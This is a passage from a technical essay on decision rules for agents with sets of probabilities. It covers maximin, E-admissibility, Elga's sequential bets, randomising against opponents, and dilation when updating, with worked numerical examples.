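3. Continuity: if the agent prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture is worse.
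4. Monotonicity: if *f*'s result is at least as good as *g*'s in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.
6. The agent is not indifferent between all options.

An agent satisfies all six axioms if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Its preferences also determine the set uniquely.

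An agent with a single prior also satisfies these axioms, since a set may have one member. But it rejects the restriction in the second axiom, holding that independence should apply to every *h*, including those whose results vary with the state. Maximin violates this full independence axiom.

In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a maximin agent prefers a bet on red, with a lower expectation of 1/3, to a bet on blue, with a lower expectation of 0. Mixing each bet half and half with a bet on yellow reverses the preference. The mixture of red and yellow has a lower expectation of 1/6, because there may be no yellow marbles. The mixture of blue and yellow has a lower expectation of 1/3, because 60 of the 90 marbles are always blue or yellow. The bet on yellow offsets the uncertainty about blue but doesn't help the bet on red.

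Full independence would also make the fifth axiom redundant. If the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, it must remain indifferent after both are mixed with *g*. Since *g* mixed with itself is *g*, a mixture of *f* and *g* is as good as *g*, and hedging never helps. The two kinds of agent therefore disagree about whether hedging against unknown odds can have value of its own.

Maximality and E-admissibility violate the first axiom instead. With only A and C available, both rules permit either option, and they still do if A's prize rises from 1 to 1.01. An agent that had been indifferent between A and C would then choose A.

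### What the rules give against a real opponent

Suppose an opponent sees which option the agent has picked and then sets *p* anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. C yields an expected utility of 0.4 at worst, and the others yield 0.25. Maximin by definition picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility, which is C. That minimum holds whatever the opponent wants or believes, provided that the set contains everything the opponent can do, though a single play can still turn out worse. If nobody is manipulating *p* and it happens to be 0.7, however, choosing C gives up 0.3 compared with A.

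E-admissibility excludes C, the option with the highest worst-case payoff, because no fixed value of *p* makes C the best choice. But this opponent's *p* depends on what the agent picks. It is 0.25 if the agent picks A and 0.75 if the agent picks B.

Maximality permits C without requiring it, so on its own it guarantees only the 0.25 that comes with A or B. A tie-break that picks the permitted option with the highest lower expectation fixes this by turning maximality into maximin. The same tie-break does not help E-admissibility, which has already excluded C.

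Over several decisions, a permissive rule without a tie-break can allow a certain loss. Suppose the opponent offers a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if E occurs. Buying is best if *p* is 0.75, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit it. The opponent then offers a second ticket, also for 0.70, that pays 1 if E does not occur. Buying it guarantees a loss of 0.40, because the agent will have paid 1.40 for a certain return of 1. But if *p* is 0.25, holding only the first ticket has an expected loss of 0.45, so both rules permit the second purchase as well. A maximin agent would have refused the first ticket at any price above 0.25.

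Minimax regret limits how far the agent can fall short of the best available option, here to 0.35, which is not the same as guaranteeing a floor. When only A and C are available, it picks A, which has the lower floor. The Hurwicz rule also picks A whenever α is below 0.7. Of these rules, maximin has the most direct justification for an agent that expects opponents. However, several philosophers have argued that maximin and its permissive rivals fail when an agent makes a series of decisions.

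### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no set of priors with more than one member is compatible with perfect rationality. The argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. The first loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows it will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and that its opinion about H will not change in between. Accepting both gains 5 whether or not H is true.

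An agent with a single probability for H accepts the first bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent never refuses both bets. If an agent's probabilities for H instead range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −5 to 12.5 and that of the second from −7.5 to 10. When the agent considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility allow it to accept or refuse either one, and maximin requires it to refuse both. The agent can therefore end up with nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

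Elga considers several possible solutions. The agent could bet as if its probability were 0.45, the midpoint of its range, and would then accept both bets. But if the evidence is too vague to support a belief of exactly 45%, it seems just as odd for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Or refusing the first bet could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts the second. By the same reasoning, people would become more confident of rain because they had chosen to wear a poncho.

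Two further proposals do not change the agent's beliefs. Under one, an agent that refuses the first bet also plans to accept the second, and carries out the plan. Under the other, each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga objects to both using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused the first bet, the second has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her the first. She has no reason to treat the two situations differently, so rationality cannot require her to. Some philosophers reject this step and hold that an agent should keep to a good plan even when breaking it looks better if the later choice is considered alone.

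Chandler replies that Elga values the first bet as if the agent could not foresee what it would do about the second. A maximin agent that looks ahead knows that if it accepts the first bet, it will also accept the second, because the two together guarantee 5, while the first alone has a worst case of −5. If it refuses the first bet, it will also refuse the second, which alone has a worst case of −7.5, and end up with 0. The agent therefore accepts both bets. Chandler proves that a maximin agent accepts at least one of the bets for any range of probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credal set, remembers what it chose, and is certain that it will still choose rationally and with the same opinion about H.

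The permissive rules fail even with these assumptions. An agent using E-admissibility cannot predict its second choice, because the rule permits either answer. Suppose it gives each answer a 50% chance. If H has probability 0.8, accepting the first bet is worth 0 (the average of 5 and −5) and refusing it is worth 5 (the average of 10 and 0), so E-admissibility permits refusing. The agent may then refuse the second bet too, since that bet is worth −7.5 if H has probability 0.1. Maximality and interval dominance permit everything that E-admissibility does, so they also allow the agent to refuse both bets.

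Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend sets of priors against Elga. They argue that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Seidenfeld's defence of the permissive rules, which Pettigrew (2025) lists in *Choosing from a point of view*, is that they only permit the bad sequence, which is less damaging than requiring it. This defence is fair for judging whether an agent is rational. It is weaker when a designer needs to know what a machine will do, because an agent that is permitted to refuse both bets will sometimes refuse them.

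Choosing a policy for both offers in advance removes the problem for all of these rules. Accepting both is worth 5 under every distribution and refusing both is worth 0, so even interval dominance excludes refusing both. An agent that does refuse both misses a gain but loses nothing to the opponent. Elga's bets are therefore a strong reason not to apply a permissive rule one step at a time, but a much weaker reason to give up sets of priors.

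### Does maximin recommend itself?

In the 2023 paper, Pettigrew argues that examples like Elga's prove little on their own, because a rule that does badly in one contrived sequence might do well enough elsewhere to compensate. Weighing the bad result against the good ones is itself a decision problem, so Pettigrew proposes applying each rule to the choice of which rule to use.

Pettigrew and colleagues make this precise with picking strategies. A picking strategy specifies one option for every decision the agent might face, and its value is the value of the option it picks. An agent that doesn't know which decision is coming, such as one leaving instructions for a stockbroker, can apply its rule to these strategies as it would to any other options. Expected utility maximisation always passes the test, because the strategy of maximising expected utility has the highest expected utility.

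Maximin can fail it. Take Ellsberg's urn again, and suppose the agent will face one of two decisions, each with probability 1/2.

| Decision | Option | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Back red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First | Back blue | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Back "not blue" | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Second | Back "not red" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

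An agent that uses maximin backs red in the first decision and "not red" in the second. Before the agent knows which decision it will face, this strategy is worth 5 on average whatever the colour, since it pays 10 in one decision and 0 in the other. The opposite strategy, backing blue or "not blue", pays 11 in one and 1 in the other, which averages 6 whatever the colour. An agent that applies maximin to whole strategies therefore rejects the only one that follows maximin in each decision.

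Pettigrew and colleagues think this counts against a rule for two reasons. If the rule were correct, its verdicts would be true, including the verdict that nobody should choose as it requires. The rule also gives the agent conflicting advice. The agent would bind itself in advance to choices that it will reject when the time comes, even though it expects no temptation and no new evidence about the urn.

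The failure depends on how likely the agent is to face each decision. If the first decision had only a 10% probability, the strategy that follows maximin would have a lower expectation of 6.33, the highest of the four strategies, so maximin would recommend itself. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a broader result for agents that assign exact probabilities to the decisions they might face, spread so that ties for the highest expected utility have probability 0. For such an agent, maximin permits a strategy only if a single distribution makes the strategy's choices best in all of those decisions, except for a set with probability 0. Maximin's own strategies often fail this condition because maximin uses different worst cases for different decisions.

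E-admissibility and maximality do better, because each accepts at least some of the strategies that comply with it. But if the decision the agent faces is independent of the state of the world, E-admissibility accepts a strategy only if a single distribution justifies all its choices, again apart from decisions with probability 0. In the urn example, it permits both options in each decision taken alone, but rejects the strategy of backing red in the first and "not red" in the second. Maximality imposes the same requirement under the conditions of the broader result, but is more lenient when the agent's probabilities over decisions are imprecise. The earlier 2023 paper classed both rules as self-undermining.

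Both rules can also rule out picking at random among the options they permit. One offer that Pettigrew uses, rescaled, is a ticket that pays 1 if E occurs, at a price spread evenly between 0 and 1. If *p* lies between 0.25 and 0.75, both rules permit either buying or declining at any price in that range. But under every distribution in the set, an agent that tosses a coin at those prices has an expected payoff 1/32 lower than one that buys whenever the price is below 0.5. An agent that acts on this comparison will choose one distribution from its set and stick to it. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far that differs from the view that several priors are reasonable but each agent should have only one.

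For an agent with opponents, the most questionable assumption is that it has an exact probability for each decision it might face. Suppose the agent will be offered one of two tickets, one that pays 1 if E occurs and one that pays 1 if E does not. The price is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that applies maximin after seeing the offer buys either ticket at any price below 0.25. If a fair coin decides which ticket is offered, this strategy has an expected value of 0.094 whatever the probability *p* of E. Buying either ticket at any price below 0.5 has an expected value of 0.125, so an agent that used maximin to choose a strategy before the coin toss would not choose the first one.

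The result changes if an opponent decides which ticket to offer, because the worst case is then the ticket whose event has a probability of 0.25. For that ticket, buying below 0.5 is worth 0 and buying below 0.25 is worth 0.031, so maximin recommends its own strategy of buying below 0.25. If the opponent can also set the price, the agent that buys below 0.5 can lose almost 0.25 in expectation, while the maximin agent loses nothing. The argument is therefore strongest when the odds of facing each decision are known, and it can fail when an opponent chooses the decisions.

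The argument also assumes that adopting a strategy does not affect which decisions the agent faces or what their options are worth. Pettigrew and colleagues set aside Newcomb's problem because the agent's way of choosing influences what is in the boxes. Any environment with a predictor can violate the same assumption.

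## Randomising when an opponent may see the choice

In the three-option problem, where the probability *p* of E lies between 0.25 and 0.75, a maximin agent that must choose a single option takes C, which guarantees 0.4. It can do better with a mixed policy, which assigns probabilities to options. For example, it can toss a fair coin and take A (which yields 1 if E happens) on heads and B (which yields 1 if E doesn't happen) on tails. The expected utility is then *p*/2 + (1−*p*)/2, which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, because any change in *p* raises the expected utility of one option as much as it lowers that of the other.

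The coin need not be exactly fair. If the agent takes A with probability *q* of at least 0.5, the worst *p* is 0.25 and the floor is 0.75 − 0.5*q*. A 60:40 mixture therefore guarantees 0.45, and any mixture beats C if A and B each have a probability below 0.7.

This assumes that *p* does not depend on how the coin lands. An opponent who picks *p* after seeing which option the coin selected can limit the agent to 0.25 in either case, so C is again the better choice.

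### Three opponents in matching pennies

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each show heads or tails. The agent gets 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't, and the opponent wants a mismatch. The agent's guaranteed expected utility depends on its policy and on what the opponent knows.

| What the opponent knows | Always heads | Heads 60% of the time | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
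| The policy and its probabilities | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The side the agent actually shows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always showing heads guarantees nothing, even against an opponent who sees nothing, because that opponent may happen to show tails every time. An opponent who knows the policy can show tails deliberately, but can't exploit a fair coin. Each policy has the same guarantee against both opponents because its lower expectation is already calculated under the worst distribution for that policy. The agent may get different amounts above its guarantee, though. If an opponent who sees nothing happens to show heads 70% of the time, always showing heads earns 0.7. If the opponent can see the side the agent shows, no policy guarantees anything.

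Other parties may be able to inspect a software agent's code or run a copy of it, so it matters whether they learn only the probabilities of its actions or the action itself. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator. An opponent who learns only that the robot plays each move with probability 1/3 gains no advantage, but one who can also predict the generator wins every time. The robot's owner could instead pick at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. An opponent who inspects the chosen robot then learns its move without having to predict any random numbers, so randomising protects the agent only if it happens after the opponent's last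 inspection.

But hiding the result doesn't always help when the other player isn't an adversary. In another of their examples, Alice may lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, both gain 20, and if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. She can pay 2 to inspect it first. If inspection reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if Alice refused to lend. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time, barely enough to make lending worthwhile. Inspection is then never worth its price, and in the only equilibrium Alice refuses to lend.

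### The minimax theorem

If the agent in the three-option problem knew *p*, its best option would be worth the larger of *p* and 1−*p*. This value is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Since *p* might be 0.5, no policy can guarantee more than that. Choosing a single option guarantees only 0.4, while the coin toss guarantees 0.5.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that mixing closes this gap in every two-player game with finitely many moves where one player's gain is the other's loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove versions for convex sets of distributions and many kinds of payoff. They assume that the opponent takes no account of the action the agent chooses. In utilities, the result is

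highest floor of any mixed policy = minimum, over all *p* in the set, of the best option's expected utility under *p*

Statisticians call the distribution that gives this minimum the least favourable distribution. A maximin policy is always best under it, because the policy yields at least the floor under every distribution in the set, and no policy yields more than the floor under the least favourable one.

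The set has to be convex for this to work. If *p* could only be 0.25 or 0.75, an agent that knew which value was correct would get 0.75, while an agent that didn't could still guarantee only 0.5. A convex set also contains the weighted averages of its members, which in effect lets the opponent randomise too.

The least favourable distribution depends on the payoffs as well as the set. If A's prize rises to 2, the best option is worth the larger of 2*p* and 1−*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1/3. The maximin policy then chooses A with probability 1/3 and guarantees 2/3. If A's prize rises to 4, the least favourable *p* is 0.25. Always choosing A guarantees 1, and tossing a coin would lower that guarantee.

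Grünwald and Dawid describe the least favourable distribution as the one that maximises a form of entropy, or unpredictability, adapted to the decision. Suppose the agent has to announce probabilities, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. The relevant entropy is then Shannon's, and the maximin policy is to announce the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent announces 0.5. Grünwald and Halpern cite this kind of agreement with familiar Bayesian answers as a reason to think maximin is less pessimistic than it is reputed to be.

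### Whether a single prior would do instead

One objection is that if every maximin policy is best under some distribution, the agent might as well have held that distribution from the start. Kuzmics (2017) makes a version of this objection in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. Kuzmics uses a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947 to argue that someone who follows Wald's approach, including the maximin rule, always chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single prior.

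The least favourable prior changes with the decision, so a maximin agent needs the whole set to work out which prior to act on. For example, an agent might face two decisions about the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. In the first, it can back heads (+6 or −4), back tails (+4 or −6) or decline. The least favourable chance of heads is 0.4, at which all three options are worth 0. In the second, the agent wins 1 for guessing the toss correctly. The least favourable chance is now 0.5, and the agent guesses at random. A Bayesian who used 0.5 for both decisions would back heads in the first, which has an expected loss of 1 if the chance is really 0.3. One who used 0.4 for both would always guess tails in the second, which has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for guessing at random.

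Even the right prior doesn't determine the right policy. At *p* = 0.5 in the three-option problem, A, B and every mixture of them are worth 0.5. An agent with only this prior could therefore choose A with certainty, which has a worst-case value of 0.25.

Kuzmics's objection is stronger against an agent that plans all its decisions together. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of the two decisions about the coin, and chooses its policy beforehand. It plans to guess tails if it has to guess. If it is offered the bets, it plans to back heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise decline. Both plans are optimal under a single prior of 0.4 for heads. Together they guarantee an expected payoff of 0.3, whereas solving the two problems separately guarantees only 0.25. But the single prior still depends on the set of priors and on how likely the agent is to face each decision. If the chance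 of being offered the bets were below 1/11, the prior would be 0.5.

When an agent uses maximin over a set of priors and can choose mixed policies, some single prior could justify its choice afterwards. The set is useful for finding that prior. The objection also depends on the opponent not seeing the selected action. If the opponent does see it, the maximin agent takes C, which is not best at any fixed *p*. A Bayesian could justify C only with a prior over how the opponent reacts.

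### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue that the preferences in Ellsberg's problems are a mistake. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested the argument with two urns. One holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. People can bet on white, green or yellow. Many choose white, which wins 49% of the time. But tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the second urn contains.

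Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that Raiffa assumes the coin toss removes the uncertainty. Raiffa calculates the chance of winning for each colour of ball and gets 50% each time. But it is just as natural to consider each result of the toss. After heads, the person holds a bet on green with unknown odds, and after tails, a bet on yellow with unknown odds. This second view makes more sense for someone who thinks the colour of the ball is settled after the toss.

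Saito's axioms allow for both views by giving each agent a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far it believes that randomising removes the uncertainty:

value of a mixture = δ × (lower expectation of the mixture) + (1−δ) × (average of the options' separate lower expectations)

The even mixture of A and B is then worth 0.5δ + 0.25(1−δ), which exceeds C's 0.4 when δ is above 0.6. Saito treats δ as a personal belief, but with a real opponent it can be read as the probability that the result of the toss stays hidden until the opponent has moved. If the result leaks more than 40% of the time, the agent should take C.

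An opponent may also commit only partly before the toss. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which nature picks a set of priors before the agent moves and a single prior from that set afterwards. Suppose nature must first restrict *p* to either 0.25–0.5 or 0.5–0.75, and can then choose within that range after seeing the selected option. In the lower range, A is worth 0.25 at worst and B 0.5, and in the upper range these values are swapped. The even mixture therefore guarantees 0.375, which is more than A or B guarantees alone but slightly less than C.

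The agent also may not carry out the option the coin selects. Once the coin has selected A, a maximin agent that reconsiders will compare A's floor of 0.25 with C's 0.4 and want to switch. Or, as Kuzmics and colleagues note, it may want to toss the coin again, and keep doing so forever. Bade (2016) points out in a preliminary draft, *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, that the toss carries no information about the urn, so an agent that sticks to its plan has to reverse a preference on learning something irrelevant. Agents that always stick to such plans behave like Bayesians, so models with sets of priors make distinctive predictions only about agents that don't always do so. A designer can avoid the problem by having a device carry out whatever the coin selects.

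Kuzmics and colleagues found that this kind of commitment mattered to people too. In one version of their experiment, people could choose a binding coin toss, which a third party carried out after the balls had been drawn from the urns. Some participants first watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's calculation and the other pointing out that the odds remain unknown after either result of the toss. The share choosing white was 37% without the videos and 23% with them, while the share choosing the coin rose from 26% to 55%. In the other version, people could only imagine a toss and then place the bet themselves. There, 45% chose white without the videos and 58% with them, a rise that could easily be chance. Among people who watched the videos, the gap between the two versions (58% against 23%) is too large to be chance, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

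Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) found no positive association between uncertainty aversion and a preference for randomising, and some uncertainty-averse subjects seemed to dislike randomising. This counts against the uncertainty aversion axiom as a description of people, but it doesn't affect the guarantee an agent gets from tossing a coin when its opponent cannot see the result.

### Games in which both players hold sets

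If the opponent also holds a set of priors, the agent has to work out what that opponent might do. *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Liu, 2013) analyses a game in which the row player has three options much like B, C and A. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Middle | 4, 10 | 4, 1 |
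| Down | 0, 1 | 10, 2 |

If both players maximise expected utility, and both know this, only one outcome is possible. Middle is never best for the row player, because Up or Down is always worth at least 5. Since the row player won't choose Middle, the column player does better with Right, so the row player chooses Down.

Liu shows that every action is reasonable if both players use maximin and neither can randomise. A row player with no idea what the column player will do chooses Middle, which guarantees at least 4. A column player who thinks Middle is possible may choose Left, and a row player who expects Left chooses Up. An agent that wrongly assumes its opponent maximises expected utility would therefore rule out moves that the opponent might well make. If both players use E-admissibility instead, the only possible outcome is again Down and Right.

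Randomising can restore the single outcome under maximin. An even mixture of Up and Down is worth 5 to the row player whatever the column player does, so a row player who trusts the coin completely never chooses Middle. In Saito's formula, the mixture is worth 5δ to a row player with no idea what to expect, and Middle remains reasonable if δ is at most 0.8. More generally, Calford (2020) proves in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents* that as δ falls, the set of strategies players can justify grows or stays the same, and that at δ = 1 it is the same as for players who maximise expected utility.

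Calford also uses past experiments to estimate how far people see randomising as a hedge. In a game with the same structure, where the safe option paid 4/11 of the top prize, 28% of row players chose it. A maximin player can justify that choice only if δ is at most 8/11. In another experiment, 30% of column players made a choice that requires a δ of at most 0.8. If the players understood the games, these figures suggest that a sizeable minority of people don't see randomising as a full hedge. But some may not have thought of tossing a coin, which is quite plausible given how the videos affected Kuzmics and colleagues' subjects.

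## Updating on evidence: how learning can widen uncertainty

The most direct way to update a credal set is prior-by-prior conditioning, which applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately:

set after learning E = all the distributions *p*( · | E), for *p* in the original set

This requires every distribution in the set to give E a probability above 0.

Updating often narrows the agent's range of probabilities. For the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, suppose the agent's probability for the 0.6 hypothesis ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. If the first toss lands heads, the range becomes 0.40 to 0.86, and if it lands tails, 0.16 to 0.63. Both ranges are slightly narrower than the original. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the whole range is within a millionth of 1. But for some events, the range gets wider whatever the agent observes.

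### Two tosses that may be linked

The standard example comes from Walley's book. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has an even chance of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in a way the agent knows nothing about. If *a* is the probability that both tosses land heads, the four outcomes have these probabilities.

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | *a* | 1/2 − *a* |
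| First toss tails | 1/2 − *a* | *a* |

The value of *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/2. At 1/2 the second toss always matches the first, at 0 it never does, and at 1/4 the tosses are independent. The probability of heads on the second toss is *a* + (1/2 − *a*), which is exactly 1/2 for every distribution in the set. Once the agent has seen the first toss, that probability is 2*a* if the toss landed heads and 1 − 2*a* if it landed tails. Either way, it can now be anything from 0 to 1.

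This is dilation. An observation dilates an event X if, for every possible result E,

lower probability of X given E < lower probability of X ≤ upper probability of X < upper probability of X given E

The new range must therefore extend beyond the old one at both ends. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call this strict dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. They also describe a milder form in which only one end has to move.

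Each distribution updates by Bayes' rule as usual. With *a* = 0.4, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after heads and falls to 0.2 after tails. The range widens because the same result raises the probability under some distributions and lowers it under others.

### Selling the ticket back

An opponent can make money from a maximin agent that updates in this way. Before the first toss, the opponent offers to sell the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. The price is 0.45, and the agent buys the ticket because it is worth 0.5 under every distribution in the set. After the agent sees the first toss, the ticket's lower expectation drops to 0. The opponent then offers to buy the ticket back for 0.05, and the agent accepts because 0.05 for certain is better than a worst case of 0. The agent has lost 0.40 however the coin lands, and the opponent didn't need to know anything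 about the link between the tosses.

E-admissibility and maximality permit the sale, since selling is better if heads now has probability 0, but they don't require it. A maximin agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss by never buying the ticket, because it foresees that it would sell it for 0.05. It then misses the expected gain of 0.05 from buying the ticket and keeping it.

Such an agent may also pay to stay ignorant. If it already holds the ticket and knows that it will be offered 0.05 for it after the first toss, it will pay up to 0.45 not to see how that toss lands. Without seeing the result, it would keep a ticket worth 0.5 rather than sell it for 0.05. An opponent who controls what the agent sees can therefore charge it for withholding the result.

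### Good's theorem and where it breaks

Free evidence cannot do this to an agent with a single prior. I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967, although Savage had already proved a version and Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in unpublished notes. Suppose the agent can choose an option now, or first see the result of an experiment at no cost. The two plans have these values:

choosing now = highest, over all options *f*, of the sum over results E of *p*(E) × (expected utility of *f* given E)

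looking first = sum over results E of *p*(E) × (highest expected utility of any option given E)

An agent that looks can still take the option it would have chosen without looking, which gives it the first value. Choosing the best option after each result does at least as well, and does better unless one option is best whatever the result. For example, the single-prior agent that considered paying 0.45 for a ticket on its coin's second toss expected to gain 0.0225 if it saw the first toss beforehand, and nothing if it didn't.

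The theorem holds only if the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. The theorem also requires that looking at the evidence does not change the odds, which can fail in a game if other players know that the agent has looked.

A maximin agent can meet all these conditions and still be worse off for looking at the evidence. The proof assumes that an option's overall value is the weighted average of its values after each result. This can fail under maximin because the worst case can differ from one result to another. In Walley's example, the worst case is *a* = 0 after heads and *a* = 1/2 after tails. No single distribution in the set makes the second toss certain to land tails after both results, but the agent values the ticket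 at 0 after either one.

Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* gives another example, taken from Seidenfeld. An event G has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a fair coin is independent of it. The coin and G "match" if the coin lands heads and G occurs, or it lands tails and G doesn't. The agent can accept a bet that pays +1 on a match and −1 otherwise, or pay 0.50 to avoid it. Before the agent sees the coin, a match has probability exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 0 and the agent accepts it. If the agent sees heads, the bet is in effect a bet on G, with a lower expectation of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If it sees tails, the bet is in effect a bet against G, with the same lower expectation. The agent therefore pays the 0.50 in either case, and beforehand it would have paid up to 0.50 not to see the coin.

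An agent with a single probability of 0.9 for G would value seeing the coin at 0.15, since it could accept the bet after heads and pay to avoid it after tails. The value is also 0.15 if the probability is 0.1, and it is 0 if the probability is 0.5. Seeing the coin would not be harmful under any single prior in the set.

Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe the conflict as one between two compelling positions: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. Seidenfeld keeps sets of priors but rejects maximin. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that E-admissibility permits an agent to refuse free evidence but never requires it to. If the agent also breaks ties by using the least informative distribution that makes some option best, it always respects the value of evidence. In the example, this means treating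 G as having probability 0.5 and accepting the bet however the coin lands. Pedersen and Wheeler doubt, though, that rationality always requires taking free evidence.

### When dilation happens

Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, and their 1994 paper reviews and extends the results. They measure how X depends on a result E by a ratio:

dependence = *p*(X and E) / (*p*(X) × *p*(E))

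The ratio is 1 if X and E are independent, above 1 if E makes X more likely, and below 1 if E makes X less likely. An observation can dilate X only if, for every result E, the credal set contains a distribution under which X and E are independent. The distributions that give X its lowest probability after E must have a ratio below 1, and the ones that give X its highest probability after E must have a ratio above 1. Distributions with a ratio of 1 form a surface in the space of all distributions, and dilation occurs only if this surface cuts through the credal set.

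Dilation requires the agent to be unsure of the direction of the dependence. If *a* in Walley's example lies between 0.30 and 0.45, then under every distribution the second toss tends to match the first. The probability of heads on the second toss is between 0.6 and 0.9 after heads and between 0.1 and 0.4 after tails, so the evidence is informative and there is no dilation. If *a* lies between 0.24 and 0.26, dilation occurs, but the probability only widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.48 to 0.52.

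Cutting through the surface is necessary for dilation but not sufficient. The doubt about the dependence must also be large enough compared with the doubt about X. For example, under ε-contamination, suppose the base distribution is two independent fair tosses and ε is 0.1. The probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before the first toss and from 0.41 to 0.59 after it, whether that toss lands heads or tails. Any ε above 0 produces dilation when the two events are independent under the base distribution. If the tosses match 60% of the time under the base distribution, dilation occurs only when ε is above 0.2.

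One of these results shows that dilation is hard to avoid. If some event has an imprecise probability, and the agent also accepts that there are independent random devices with known odds, then some event dilates. Suppose G has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and an independent event has probability 0.7, so the chance of both is between 0.42 and 0.56. A fair coin matches if it lands heads when both events occur and tails otherwise. The probability of a match is exactly 1/2 before the agent sees the coin, but it ranges from 0.42 to 0.56 after heads and from 0.44 to 0.58 after tails. As Wasserman and Seidenfeld put it, an agent that admits fair coins and insists on never dilating cannot have imprecise probabilities.

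Some families of distributions resist dilation. Among the usual symmetric neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution, resistance depends on the set's shape rather than its size, and the only immune sets are those that limit the ratio between the densities at any two points.

Ordinary statistical data also seem to cause less trouble. Suppose the agent divides a coin's possible chances of heads into ten equal intervals, gives each a probability of exactly 0.1, and leaves open how that probability is spread within the interval. One toss dilates only the two intervals next to 0.5. The probability of the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 then ranges from 0.074 to 0.109 after heads and from 0.093 to 0.130 after tails. With a hundred intervals, still only the middle two dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about, and advised robust Bayesians neither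 to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

### A failed characterisation, and distention

In *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition that they believed was equivalent to dilation. It requires that, for each result E, all distributions that put X near the bottom of its new range have a dependence ratio below 1, and all that put it near the top have a ratio above 1. In 2015 they restated the condition with a limit on what counts as near. Nielsen and Stewart refuted both versions in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (2021), using a set made from two distributions and their weighted averages.

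| Probability of X | First distribution | Second distribution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.250 to 0.625 |
| After E | 0.273 | 0.833 | 0.273 to 0.833 |
| After not-E | 0.923 | 0.056 | 0.056 to 0.923 |

After E, the distribution that gives X the lowest probability has come down from 0.625, and the one that gives it the highest has gone up from 0.25, as the condition requires. The same holds after not-E with the distributions swapped. But the range after E doesn't reach below 0.25, so the observation does not dilate X. The condition is necessary for dilation but not sufficient. The mistake in the proof was to look for a distribution that had the right probability for X before the observation rather than after it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's 1994 paper already contained a correct condition for observations with two possible results.

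An agent can still be exploited even if its set doesn't meet the definition. In this example the upper probability rises after either result, which is enough for an opponent to exploit. A maximin agent will sell a ticket on X for 0.63, since it expects to pay out at most 0.625. It will then buy the ticket back for 0.83 after E or 0.92 after not-E, so it loses at least 0.20 either way.

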